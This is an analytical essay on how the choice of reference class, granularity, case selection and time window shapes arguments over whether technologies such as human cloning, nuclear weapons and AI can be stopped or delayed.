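# Reference class and timescale choices in arguments about technological inevitability

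## What it means to call a technology inevitable

Technological inevitability is the claim that a technology will arrive whatever people decide about it. The claim comes up whenever a government, a profession or a company considers banning or slowing a line of research, and both sides usually argue from history. Some people cite inventions that laws and taboos failed to stop, while others cite inventions that never came or came decades late, and quite often they cite the same invention.

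Human cloning was once called inevitable. Researchers at the Roslin Institute cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and soon afterwards the physicist Richard Seed promised to clone a human being before any law could forbid it. "Cloning is inevitable," Seed wrote in the magazine *WIRED* in 1998. "If I don't do it, someone else will." Dave Karpf, who reread the magazine's old issues in 2024, found that this had not happened and concluded that governments have real power over where science goes. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, allow that cloning looks like "a genuine counterexample" to their own belief in inevitability, but discount it because they think one human generation is too short a test. They and Karpf agree that nobody has cloned a human being, but disagree about what calling a technology "inevitable" commits a person to, and by when.

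### Four claims under one word

People use the word for at least four claims, and it helps to give each a name.

- The completion claim: the technology will exist some day.
- The schedule claim: it will arrive in roughly a fixed order relative to other technologies, and at roughly a fixed date.
- The replacement claim: no single actor can prevent it, because somebody else would do the work instead.
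- The delay claim: nobody, alone or together with others, can hold it back long enough to matter.

Old predictions about cloning made different kinds of claims. In *Cloning Can't Be Stopped* (MIT Technology Review, 2002), the historian Daniel Kevles made the completion claim that "someday, somewhere" a biologist would implant a cloned embryo in a willing woman, and he added that the practice would spread if the procedure were safe. Nothing since has contradicted the first part of that prediction. *WIRED*'s February 2001 cover made a schedule claim, that someone would clone a human within twelve months, and a year later that prediction had failed. Seed's "someone else will" is the replacement claim, and it has also done badly, since Seed did not clone anyone and nobody took his place. But the biologist Rudolf Jaenisch told MIT Technology Review that reproductive cloning faced a fundamental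 biological problem that more technical advances would not overcome. If he was right, the absence of a rival to Seed is weak evidence that laws can hold rivals back.

Much of the confusion comes from using evidence for one of these claims to support another. Barnett and colleagues recount that Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. This is good evidence for the replacement claim, at least for aluminium, because the world would have had the process even if Hall had become a lawyer. But it is no evidence about the effect of a rule that binds everyone, since nobody was trying to stop either man.

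The delay claim, that no coalition of governments can delay a technology long enough to matter, is much stronger than the completion claim, that the technology will eventually be built. The birth of a human clone in 2150 would prove Kevles right, but it would also mean that the bans of the 1990s had delayed cloning by a century and a half, much longer than most legislators hope for. The delay claim is the one that matters to someone deciding whether a ban is worth the trouble. Proving it would also prove that no single government can prevent the technology, but proving only the latter would leave open what twenty governments could do together.

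Whether a delay is "long enough to matter" also depends on what someone wants it for. Five years may be plenty for a legislature that wants to write safety rules, but useless to someone who thinks the technology should never exist. Two people can therefore expect the same delay and disagree about whether the technology is inevitable. The schedule claim is similarly loose. If a technology's date is fixed only to within ten years either way, the legislature could still get the five years it wanted.

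The truth of the replacement claim can also depend on how many people believe it. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) study arguments about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks. They observe that those who expect it to come regardless have a strong motive to develop it first. If it does become inevitable, they argue, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. The technology would then arrive because of what each competitor expected the others to decide, rather than "whatever people decide".

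### Bostrom's completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most careful version of the completion claim, which he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He conjectures that if research and development do not effectively stop, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Here, a possible technology is one consistent with physical law and the materials available.

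Bostrom's conjecture is about capabilities, and several technologies may lead to the same capability. Some of the people who wanted cloning in 2002 were infertile couples hoping for a genetically related child. If medicine gives them one another way, the conjecture could still be true even if no human is ever cloned. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* gives a common paraphrase, that humanity will eventually obtain all the technological capabilities that physics allows. This version omits "important basic", so anyone who accepts it must also expect humanity to obtain many trivial capabilities that nobody may ever bother to develop.

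Bostrom gives two mechanisms by which neglected capabilities would eventually be developed. Researchers may reach the capability indirectly, while working on something else, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Both mechanisms apply to restricted technologies as well as merely unfashionable ones, which makes the conjecture a strong claim. It allows an exception if research ceases, but a ban in one field does not meet that condition. Research has to cease more or less everywhere, because otherwise progress in the surrounding sciences keeps making the ban easier to break.

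Bostrom stresses that the conjecture could be false in two ways. A capability might be physically possible but so hard to reach that even an indefinitely long effort would fail. Or people might be able to develop the technology but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere. This second possibility is permanent restraint, where restraint means deciding not to develop or use a technology that one had some reason to want. The conjecture therefore implies that permanent restraint will not happen for capabilities that are important, basic and reachable in no other way, but it does not prove that such restraint is impossible. Bostrom adds that one may find the general idea plausible and still look for exceptions, or accept the conjecture and expect research to stop before the work is complete.

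The conjecture does not say when capabilities will arrive or in what order, and these omissions matter to a forecaster as much as what it does claim. Bostrom accepts that funding one field over another brings some capabilities sooner. He also considers it tenable that, if history were re-run, the Industrial Revolution might have happened at another time and place, or not at all. Nor does obtaining a capability imply that anyone will use it. The same essay uses a journey to show how someone can be confident about the end without knowing the middle. A traveller's position after one hour may be hard to predict, but her position after five hours is easy to predict because she will have arrived. The drawback is that waiting can never refute a claim with no date, since the conjecture treats any restriction that still holds as one that has not failed yet.

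### Reference classes and base rates

A forecaster needs past cases to estimate dates or odds. A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case, and the base rate is the share of those cases that had the outcome. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "outside view" for forecasting from the base rate while setting aside the details of the new case. The inside view relies on those details instead. LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* reports a study in which Japanese students expected, on average, to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, which is when they said they had finished similar work in the past.

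Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that a new ban on some technology will last twenty years. (The figures here are invented.) Of 40 earlier bans on the forecaster's list, 10 lasted that long, so the base rate is 25 per cent. But the new ban is international, and 6 of the 8 international bans lasted, or 75 per cent. It also concerns a medical technique, and only 1 of the 10 medical bans lasted, or 10 per cent. No earlier ban was both international and medical. All three figures are correct and the new ban belongs to all three classes, so the forecaster cannot tell from the list which figure to use.

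This is the reference class problem, which John Venn set out in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Every event has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. The chance that a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis will live to sixty-one depends on whether he is counted among Englishmen of fifty or among people with tuberculosis. Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem in the twentieth century, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works well for life insurance, but it gives little guidance with only 40 bans. Narrowing the class leads the forecaster to international medical bans, an empty class, while getting reliable statistics means widening it again towards the whole list.

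Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects the main rivals to the frequency theory of probability as well, including the theory that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. Hájek says the versions that avoid the problem give no guidance on what to believe. His own remedy is to treat conditional probability as basic. A ban can then have one probability of lasting given that it is international and another given that it is medical, without contradiction. This removes the question of which probability is the true one, but Hájek concedes that a forecaster still has to choose one to act on.

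*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes predictions about many individuals at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million policies makes predictions of the first kind, while someone asking about one technology has a single case and a few dozen precedents. Kahneman's advice for such a person, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), is to try more than one class. If the answers roughly agree, the estimate is probably about right. If they are 10, 25 and 75 per cent, the question needs more thought.

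### Reference class tennis

People in a dispute seldom try several reference classes. Each side picks the class that suits it and rejects the other's, a habit that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named "reference class tennis". *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) gives three classes for a single event, the arrival of AI that can improve itself. A contributor to the forum LessWrong had grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had allegedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson grouped it with the rare jumps in the rate of growth, such as those brought by farming and industry. Yudkowsky would have grouped it with the origin of life if he had to choose. The three classes imply, respectively, little change, a faster-growing world economy, and a complete break with the past.

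Yudkowsky objects that the outside view earned its reputation on essays and Christmas shopping, where a new case differs from the old ones no more than the old ones differ from one another. Hanson had rejected so strict a condition years earlier. *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Hanson, 2005) answered the objection that nothing in the past resembles AI by proposing a reference class of occasions when someone predicted an event and said that nothing else was like it. The answer is clever, and it also illustrates the dispute over which reference class to use. Hanson gave a more useful reply in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, where he suggested comparing the track records of the abstractions that each side relies on.

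Manheim (2020), in *Multitudinous outside views*, points out that choosing a reference class requires some prior idea of which events are similar, so an inside view is involved from the start. Armstrong (2017), in *The Outside View isn't magic*, thinks the solution is an explanatory model, since people who understand why something happens no longer need to argue over what it resembles. That seems right, but for restricted technologies such a model would have to explain why some bans hold and others collapse. The only way to test it is against past bans, which someone must first choose and count.

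### Granularity, case selection and time window

Most of the disagreement over that counting comes down to three choices, and cloning shows all of them at work.

Granularity is how finely one divides technologies, actors and stages of development. By 2002, as Kevles noted, scientists had cloned cattle, pigs, mice, goats, cats and rabbits, and polls found most Americans in favour of cloning human embryos for research. If all this counts as one technology, cloning went ahead despite loud objections, but if the birth of a cloned child counts as a separate technology, 24 countries had banned it and no cloned child appeared.

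Case selection is the choice of which precedents to count. Kevles reasoned from artificial insemination, in vitro fertilization and surrogate motherhood. Moralists had condemned all three, yet all three had become commonplace, which suggested that cloning would too. A critic could start instead from techniques that doctors have mostly left alone, such as heritable gene editing, and get a very different base rate. In *No True Scotland*, Maas discusses an extreme form of case selection, in which people who believe that technology follows a set path dismiss every society that took another path as not properly technological, so that no evidence could count against them. Maas prefers to admit cases generously and argue about their weight afterwards.

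The time window is the period over which a restriction is observed or a forecast is supposed to hold. *WIRED*'s prediction failed over a window of one year, and the restriction on human cloning succeeded over the twenty-eight years from Dolly to Karpf's essay. Barnett and colleagues want a longer window because they think cloning would take many decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a competitive advantage. By that standard, the test has hardly begun, and its result may not be known within the lifetime of anyone now alive.

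## The case that technologies cannot be stopped, and the case that they can

Barnett and colleagues can be patient about cloning because they base their belief in inevitability on a view of how inventions come about. In their view, every invention needs earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope, for example, before somebody had learned to grind lenses. Inventions therefore form a "tech tree", in which each step opens only after the steps below it, and people discover this tree rather than design it. The essay compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. Government bans on a technology are barriers in the stream that will "only delay the inevitable".

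Prerequisites rule out some orders of invention, but they do not make anyone take a step that has become possible. The argument also depends on people taking such steps promptly. As evidence that they do, Barnett and colleagues point out that inventors who have never heard of each other arrive at the same thing at about the same time, and that societies with no contact develop similar technologies. They also infer from the chip maker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a language model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. If inventions usually follow their prerequisites that closely, people have little control over when inventions appear or in what order.

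### Inventions made more than once

The telephone is the usual example of near-simultaneous invention. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design. The patent office recorded Bell's papers as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. (Roughly) Daily (2025) quotes the writer Brian Potter on a later pair, Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce, who both patented integrated circuits in 1959.

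Stories like these prove little by themselves, since a few of the many inventions in history would coincide by luck anyway. Sociologists therefore began to count such cases, and in 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, the telephone and the discovery of Neptune. According to AcaWiki's summary of their article, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable if the preconditions are in place, but unknowable in advance. A forecaster cannot use preconditions that people recognise only after the invention has arrived.

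The discoveries on the list were also further apart in time than "simultaneous" suggests. The list counts Gregor Mendel's 1865 work on heredity and its independent rediscovery by three biologists in 1900 as one discovery. It does the same for Immanuel Kant and Pierre-Simon Laplace, who proposed 41 years apart that the solar system had formed from a cloud. Most of the gaps are much shorter, but 35 or 41 years would be a long time for a ban to hold.

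The psychologist Dean Simonton later pooled Ogburn and Thomas's list with several others and got 1,546 cases. As Kelly explains in *What Technology Wants* (2010), Simonton sorted the cases by their number of discoverers and found that they followed a Poisson distribution. This is the pattern to expect when many people each have a small, independent chance of bringing something about. If discoveries have *m* independent discoverers on average, the share with exactly *k* discoverers is

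e^(−m) × m^k / k!

The technology writer Kevin Kelly takes the fit as a sign that chance decides who discovers what. If so, inventors are more or less interchangeable, and others would have made their inventions without them.

The formula also has a consequence less favorable to the inevitability argument. If *m* is 1 (an illustrative figure, not Simonton's estimate), then of every 1,000 discoveries within reach in some period, 264 would have two or more discoverers, 368 would have one, and 368 would have none. A historian who collected the 264 multiples would have an impressive catalogue, but it would not show the 368 discoveries that everyone had missed.

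Those missed discoveries would eventually be made, because people keep looking. If *m* is 1 per decade, the chance that a given discovery has still not happened falls from 37 per cent after ten years to 5 per cent after thirty and less than 1 per cent after fifty. The completion claim is therefore true given enough time, although nobody could predict the date of any one discovery to within a decade. These figures hold only if the search continues at the same rate. A ban that drove away nine-tenths of the searchers would raise the average wait from ten years to a hundred, so on this simple model a technology that is almost certain to arrive eventually can still be easy to delay.

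The sociologist Robert Merton thought the catalogues were far too short. He argued that many multiples never come to light because researchers drop a problem when they hear somebody else has solved it. He concluded that independent multiple discovery is the normal pattern, and that discoveries made only once need "special explanation". Surveys give him some support. In 1974 Warren Hagstrom asked 1,718 American academic scientists whether anyone had ever anticipated their work, and 46 per cent said once or twice, while 16 per cent said three or more times.

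Adam Jaffe's study of patents is weaker evidence than it looks, because the disputes he examined were already limited to near-simultaneous inventions. In 45 per cent of them, both parties could prove that they had a working model within six months of each other, but inventors seldom fight over priority with someone who arrived twenty years later. Merton's argument is hard to test. Nobody bothers to reinvent a thing that everyone already has, so the lack of a second inventor does not show either that there could not have been one or that there would have been.

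The number of multiples also depends on how alike two inventions must be to count as the same. INSEAD Knowledge describes a modern dataset of 10,927 pairs of scientific papers that share credit for a discovery. The dataset includes four measures of similarity, and users choose how similar two papers must be to count as twins. The choice can matter a great deal, as it does for the light bulb. Historians have found 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, with different filaments, wires and bases. The inventor Danny Hillis told Kelly that tens of thousands of people may conceive of the same invention, but that only about a tenth of them see how it might be done, and that the number falls by about the same factor at each further step until one person gets the world to adopt it. The count of inventors is therefore large for the idea of electric light but drops to Edison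 alone for the bulb that caught on. Kelly accepts this and holds that the general idea of an invention is inevitable but its particular form is not.

### Replacing an inventor and opposing an invention

All this supports the replacement claim, as the aluminium case did. If Bell had died in 1875, Americans would probably have bought Gray's telephones. Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson thinks somebody else would have come up with even relativity, though at least ten years later.

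A ban, by contrast, changes the conditions for every inventor at once. Bell and Gray worked in the same country, knew much the same things about electricity, and could expect the same patent law to reward whoever won. Inventors with so much in common tend to succeed together, and for the same reason they would tend to fail together if a government took away the market or made the work a crime. The fact that one inventor can replace another therefore doesn't show that an invention would survive a ban. As with aluminium, nobody was trying to stop the inventions in these catalogues, so they can't show whether a ban would work.

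Nuclear research during the Second World War comes a little closer to a test. The physicist Spencer Weart found that six teams, in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, had each worked out the four-factor formula, which engineers use to calculate the critical mass for a chain reaction. They did so despite secrecy, which suggests that hiding results is a poor way to prevent a discovery. But these governments wanted the work done at home and were hiding it from one another, so the case provides no evidence on whether prohibition works. Four of the teams treated the formula only as theory, two used it in experiments, and one of those two built a bomb. Knowing the formula was far from enough to build the weapon, which also took money and a decision to spend it.

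The transistor had a similar history in peacetime. *Progression of the Inevitable*, an earlier essay by Kelly, recounts that two German physicists at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris invented a transistor two months after Bell Labs did. France was putting its science funds into nuclear power, Westinghouse saw no home market, and the laboratory closed. The world still got transistors from America, so one country's lack of interest didn't stop the technology, though it had a large effect on who had the industry.

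### Societies that never met

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that both nevertheless had irrigation, cities on rectangular grids, the number zero, tax officials and professional armies. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, much as evolution produced the camera-like eye separately in vertebrates and in octopuses and their relatives. The comparison is striking, but they chose the similarities themselves and did not count the differences.

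The best evidence that inventions have a natural order comes from prehistory. The archaeologist John Troeng catalogued 53 innovations that arose independently in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in east Asia and Australia. People in the Americas also developed 22 of them. With a statistician's help, Kelly compared the order in which the innovations appeared in each region and found a correlation of 0.93 for the first three regions and 0.85 for all four, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Some of this shared order is plain logic, since people need thread before they can weave cloth. But Kelly also reports that metalwork always came after pottery, and sewing after the first rock art, and neither pattern has an obvious explanation.

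Troeng's catalogue leaves out anything that arose in only one or two regions, so inventions that most of the world never made cannot lower the correlation. The correlation also compares only the order of inventions in each region, not their dates. Suppose that people in one region made three inventions 40,000, 30,000 and 20,000 years ago, and people in another made the same three 12,000, 6,000 and 1,000 years ago. The correlation would be 1, even though the second region made each invention 19,000 to 28,000 years later. It therefore cannot be used to judge whether a ban could delay a technology by twenty years.

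Barnett and colleagues cite three failed restrictions as examples of opposition to technology. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored the printing press in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, but Protestantism still grew. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, and the policy collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

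These cases are more relevant than the telephone because rulers were trying to stop something. In each case, however, they were trying to contain a technology that already existed, and copying a machine is usually easier than inventing it. The monarchs wanted to suppress heresy rather than presses, so the growth of Protestantism does not show that they failed to stop a technology. Three failures are also weak evidence of how often restrictions fail unless someone counts the successes too. The essay's conclusion is accordingly narrower than its talk of streams and valleys suggests. It holds that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when the technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, though delay or regulation may still be possible. The essay argues that nuclear power is not a counterexample to this narrower claim, because people had other ways to make electricity.

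### Valuable technologies that people slowed or left alone

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) points out that most conceivable machines are worthless and nobody builds them. She grants that no serious believer in inevitability expects otherwise, but argues that the same reasoning applies to dangerous inventions. If a technology would ruin whoever made it, and they knew this, they would have no economic incentive to build it. They might still build it by mistake, or because the harm would fall on other people or come much later.

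Her main evidence concerns valuable technologies. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace adds nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human genetic modification and several others. She guesses that caution or ethics has kept research or use of each of these far below what it could have been. The list loosely mixes technologies that people were slow to develop with ones they developed but were slow to use, and farmers do grow genetically modified crops. It is much stronger evidence that people often delay valuable technologies than that they can give them up permanently.

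Penicillin is a harder case for determinists to explain because nobody was opposing it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year in 1930, so there was plenty of demand. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are "feebler than commonly thought". A determinist could answer that the chemists of 1928 still lacked some technique they needed. That may be right, but the determinist has to say which technique, because otherwise any delay could be attributed to a missing prerequisite.

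Grace also suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat any force greater than zero as unlimited, so that a halt that cannot last forever might as well last "essentially zero time". She admits that this diagnosis may be unfair. But it fits the phrase "only delay the inevitable", which implies that even a barrier that holds for thirty years is worthless. Penicillin was delayed for eleven years. At the 1930 rate, bacterial illnesses would have killed 3.3 million Americans in that time, and the drug would have saved some of them. Barnett and colleagues want to hurry because delay can do such great harm, but anyone who takes the lives lost to a delay seriously cannot consistently dismiss the delay as too short to matter.

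Grace disputes the replacement claim, that somebody else will always step in. She argues that a great deal of coordination happens without the world treaty people imagine is needed, which every party would be eager to break. Hardly anyone eats sand, because hardly anyone wants to, and hardly anyone wears Victorian dress, because it would look odd. She thinks human cloning and genetic modification are similar, since many countries barely pursue them despite having no agreement to hold back. Just as shared conditions can lead many inventors to succeed at once, a shared fear or distaste can lead many to hold back at once. It is harder to say how many would hold back from something that promised to make them rich or safe, since the sand example involves no such temptation.

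The legal scholar Matthijs Maas adds examples of technologies that were never built. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he argues that states have abandoned many strategically promising projects, from nuclear-powered aircraft to a Soviet internet, even though many people at the time thought them inevitable. Historians and the public tend to forget such projects, because an unbuilt weapon is easier to overlook than one that exists. When people do remember one, they often assume it could never have worked.

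Some invented figures show how large the effect could be. Suppose that governments considered 100 technologies, built 60 and abandoned 40, and that people remember nine-tenths of those built but only a quarter of those abandoned. People then recall 54 built and 10 abandoned, and put the rate of abandonment at 16 per cent instead of 40. There can also be an error in the other direction, because some abandoned projects would have failed anyway. If half of them would have, governments gave up only 20 of 80 workable technologies, or 25 per cent. Maas concedes that perceived cost, political infighting and doubts about feasibility ended many of the projects, while concern about risk or treaties was decisive in only a few.

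This weakens the argument that a society can stop a technology because it is dangerous, since only the few deliberate cases on Maas's long list support it. But a viable project that ended because two ministries quarrelled is still a good counterexample to the claim that technologies arrive whatever people decide. Maas does not expect restraint to come easily for AI, which lacks several of the features that made restraint easier in the past.

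### Replies to the 2025 essay

Several critics answered Barnett and colleagues directly, some with much better points than others. The longest reply, *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025), begins with the wheel, which the essay had listed among the inventions that civilizations developed independently. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but had no carts. The usual explanation is that they lacked draught animals. Luke Drago, who co-founded an AI company, rejects this because people can push handcarts, and because the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. The Maya even built paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long.

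This objection succeeds against the idea that each problem has one efficient solution which societies reliably find. It is weaker against Bostrom's completion conjecture, which is about obtaining capabilities, since anyone who can make a wheeled toy has arguably obtained the wheel. Drago's other historical examples are similar. Greek craftsmen built a geared device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. A gap of some 1,500 years with no ban in force is strong evidence against a fixed schedule, but it is consistent with the claim that such machines would come back one day.

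Drago sees this escape route and objects that it makes the claim unfalsifiable, like Bostrom's undated conjecture. Restricting the claim to technologies with a decisive advantage also makes it unfalsifiable if people judge the advantage by whether the technology arrived. Both criticisms are sound, but the second could be answered by rating each technology's advantage before learning what became of it, which the essay does not do.

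Drago also notices that the paper's claim narrows. The claim is first that technologies emerge "almost spontaneously" once conditions allow, but later it covers only those with overwhelming advantages. This narrowing matters more than Drago suggests, because most of the evidence supports only the broad claim. Neptune and the decimal point, for example, gave nobody a decisive military advantage. Without the catalogues of such discoveries, the narrow claim rests on nuclear weapons and three failed restrictions.

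Drago also argues that the arrival date of a technology isn't fixed, because spending can bring it forward. Subsidies supported solar power for years before it could compete on price, and the Apollo programme put people on the moon long before any market would have. These examples don't show that anyone can stop a technology, but if a decision to spend money can bring one forward by decades, a decision not to spend it means the technology arrives decades later.

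The essay ends by inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago sees this as hypocrisy, since people who believed in inevitability would not need to do anything. But people can consistently try to speed up something they expect anyway. The invitation does imply that effort can change when the technology arrives.

Other critics stress how much can depend on one person. In September 1983 Soviet warning systems reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning a false alarm and did not report an attack, which may have prevented a nuclear war. The example has little bearing on whether technologies can be stopped. A nuclear war would have delayed invention by wrecking the societies that do it, and even Bostrom's conjecture allows for an end to research. But that does not mean one decision could have kept the world from getting,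 say, the mobile phone.

Critics have also suggested that humanity may learn to cooperate far better than it does now, and could then choose which technologies to develop and in what order. The history of multiple discovery does not rule this out. But it is a hope about future institutions, and anyone who relies on it has to explain why those institutions would be ready before the technology is.

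*Water Above the Ocean* concedes more than the other replies and may be the hardest to answer. It is by a self-described technodeterminist, who accepts that technology does a great deal to shape societies. The essay responds to the image of the stream by pointing out that plenty of water is not at the bottom of the sea, including ice that has been frozen for a million years. Similarly, the Amish have kept to their own ways despite strong incentives to change. The essay also argues that the route can matter even when the destination is fixed. The United States, Canada and India would all have left British rule sooner or later, but India's departure displaced millions of people and left it with border disputes that continue today. The Amish are a poor model for a ban, since they restrain only themselves while everyone around them drives. The point about routes holds, though, even if nobody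 can prevent the technology in the end. The replies show that the narrow claim about technologies with quick, overwhelming advantages is poorly supported, but they don't show that it is false.

### Arguments about time frames

Much of this dispute depends on how long each side is prepared to wait, and Fisher and Severini find the same in arguments over whether AI will transform society. They contrast people who expect that it will, whom they call "transformationalists", with a looser group of sceptics. They argue that technical knowledge does not settle the disagreement, because it depends on three other questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, what time frame suits a prediction about technology, and whether growth will stay exponential.

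The inventor Ray Kurzweil traces trends from the beginning of the universe and extends them to the 2040s and beyond. The economist Daron Acemoglu refuses to estimate the effects of AI more than ten years ahead. They could expect very different futures even if they agreed about every existing AI system.

A long dispute between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis shows why data may not help. Modis holds that growth under competition follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off at a ceiling. Kurzweil says they differ only over how long the levelling takes. In the standard S-curve, the percentage shortfall from pure exponential growth equals the percentage of the ceiling already reached. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, the S-curve is 1 per cent below the exponential, a gap no one could detect in untidy historical data. At half the ceiling the gap is 50 per cent, so much of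 the growth is over by the time the data can settle the dispute.

Some answers to such questions can be checked against later data, so Fisher and Severini go too far when they say that the answers are not open to scientific proof. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent. It has since reached about 92 per cent in the United States. Modis offered the number only as an illustration, but later readers could still check it. Forecasts from either side that give neither a level nor a date cannot be corrected in this way.

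People who disagree about whether technologies can be stopped also differ in the time frames they use, what they count, and which cases they include. The table gives each side's typical assumptions, though individual authors depart from them in places.

| Choice | People cannot stop technologies | People can stop technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Broad capabilities, such as electric light or automation. Different designs count as one invention, and humanity counts as one actor. | Particular projects and uses, such as a vaccine trial, a cart or a nuclear-powered aircraft. Each country or company makes its own decision. |
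| Cases | Inventions that several people made independently, and technologies that spread in spite of controls. Projects that nobody completed seldom appear. | Technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never put to use, including some that might not have worked. |
| Time window | Open-ended, and often centuries long. A restriction still in force has not yet succeeded. | Years or decades. A delay counts as a success even if the technology comes later. |

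## Deciding what counts as one technology and what counts as stopping it

A forecaster who wants to avoid inheriting either side's assumptions should decide what counts as a single case, and what has to happen for it to count as a technology that people stopped, before looking at any cases. Someone who already knows how the cases turned out can nearly always define a case in a way that gives the answer they hoped for, and may do so without noticing.

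### Four divisions

A forecaster can define a technology as a broad function or as a specific device. France gave up its hovertrain, which floated on a cushion of air, and Maas, in his Verfassungsblog essay, blames conflicts of interest within the French elite. But France did get very fast trains, which run on steel rails. The hovertrain therefore counts as a stopped technology only if the forecaster is counting devices rather than functions.

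Whether a technology counts as stopped also depends on which places are considered. According to Maas, nobody in England pursued mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The Dutch, who had no such worry, sawed timber with windmills. The mistake kept mechanised sawmills out of England but did not affect whether they existed elsewhere.

A technology can also be stopped at different stages. Research shows that something could work, development produces a working version, deployment puts it in place, and then it may be used. The United States researched space-based missile defences in the 1980s but did not deploy them, whereas it used weather control over Vietnam before treaties ended the practice. Both technologies were stopped, but a government that wants to prevent a technology from being misused needs to know whether it can still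 act at the last stage or has to act at the first.

The last division is the outcome, and each possible outcome needs its own kind of evidence.

- Never built. Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, stayed on the drawing board. This is the easiest outcome to check, although it can only ever be true so far.
- Delayed. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. To call this a delay, one has to estimate when the shuttle could have come. It was also not restraint, since nobody had decided against it.
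- Limited in scale. People built the technology but used much less of it than they otherwise would have, as many say of nuclear power. This takes an estimate of how much they would have used.
- Abandoned after use. The United States put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, in Project Westford, and then dropped the idea. Nobody can say that such a technology was impossible, but it may have become unnecessary, and communications satellites soon did the same job.

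One technology can pass through several of these categories. Electric cars had as large a share of the American market as their rivals in the 1900s, then nearly vanished, and are now common again. An observer in 1950 would have called them abandoned, but one today would call them delayed. Recording the dates of these changes is therefore better than assigning a single label.

Two options for breadth, two for geography, four for stage and four for outcome make 64 ways to describe one history. Many of them make little sense for any given technology, but even five or six sensible ones give an advocate enough room to choose one that supports their case. Forecasters can guard against this by writing a fully specified prediction, such as "no country that had not tested a nuclear weapon by 1970 will test one by 2000", before looking up what happened. That prediction was false, because India tested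 in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998. It also leaves out South Africa, which built bombs without openly testing one, so a forecaster who cares about arsenals should have written "build" instead of "test".

### Counting nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a good example because scholars have documented them unusually well and both sides cite them. Barnett and colleagues treat them as the "true test" of whether humanity can control technology, and think humanity failed it because many countries built the weapons and kept them despite international efforts. Maas counts them as evidence of restraint because states abandoned most of the "~31-38" weapons programmes they undertook or considered.

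If the unit is the whole world, there is one case, and people built the bomb. That settles the completion claim for nuclear weapons, but it is of very little use as a base rate, because a single case can only give 0 or 100 per cent.

Counting by country gives more cases. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, found that 31 countries had at least explored a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1930s. Of these, 17 launched a programme and ten acquired deliverable weapons. The other 21, or 68 per cent, stopped short of acquiring them, which supports the lower end of Maas's range. If 38 countries were counted and the same ten had acquired weapons, the figure would be 74 per cent.

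But "abandoned" overstates what most of the 21 countries did, because 14 of them considered nuclear weapons without ever launching a programme. Of the 17 countries that did launch one, ten (59 per cent) got the bomb. So most countries that considered nuclear weapons never got them, but most that started a programme did. Both statements are true, but either could mislead an audience if quoted alone.

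Scholars also disagree about individual countries. An earlier dataset by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way lists Argentina as pursuing nuclear weapons from 1978 to 1990. Jacques Hymans, who studied the case in detail, concluded that Argentina never had a weapons project, and removed it. Jo and Gartzke record no programme for Australia, because it joined a British project instead of running its own, and none for Egypt, because its ambitions never became a programme. Sources also differ on the number of launched programmes. The Belfer Center, which published the 2017 paper, gives 17 in its summary, while a notice on nonproliferation.org gives Bleek's figure as 16.

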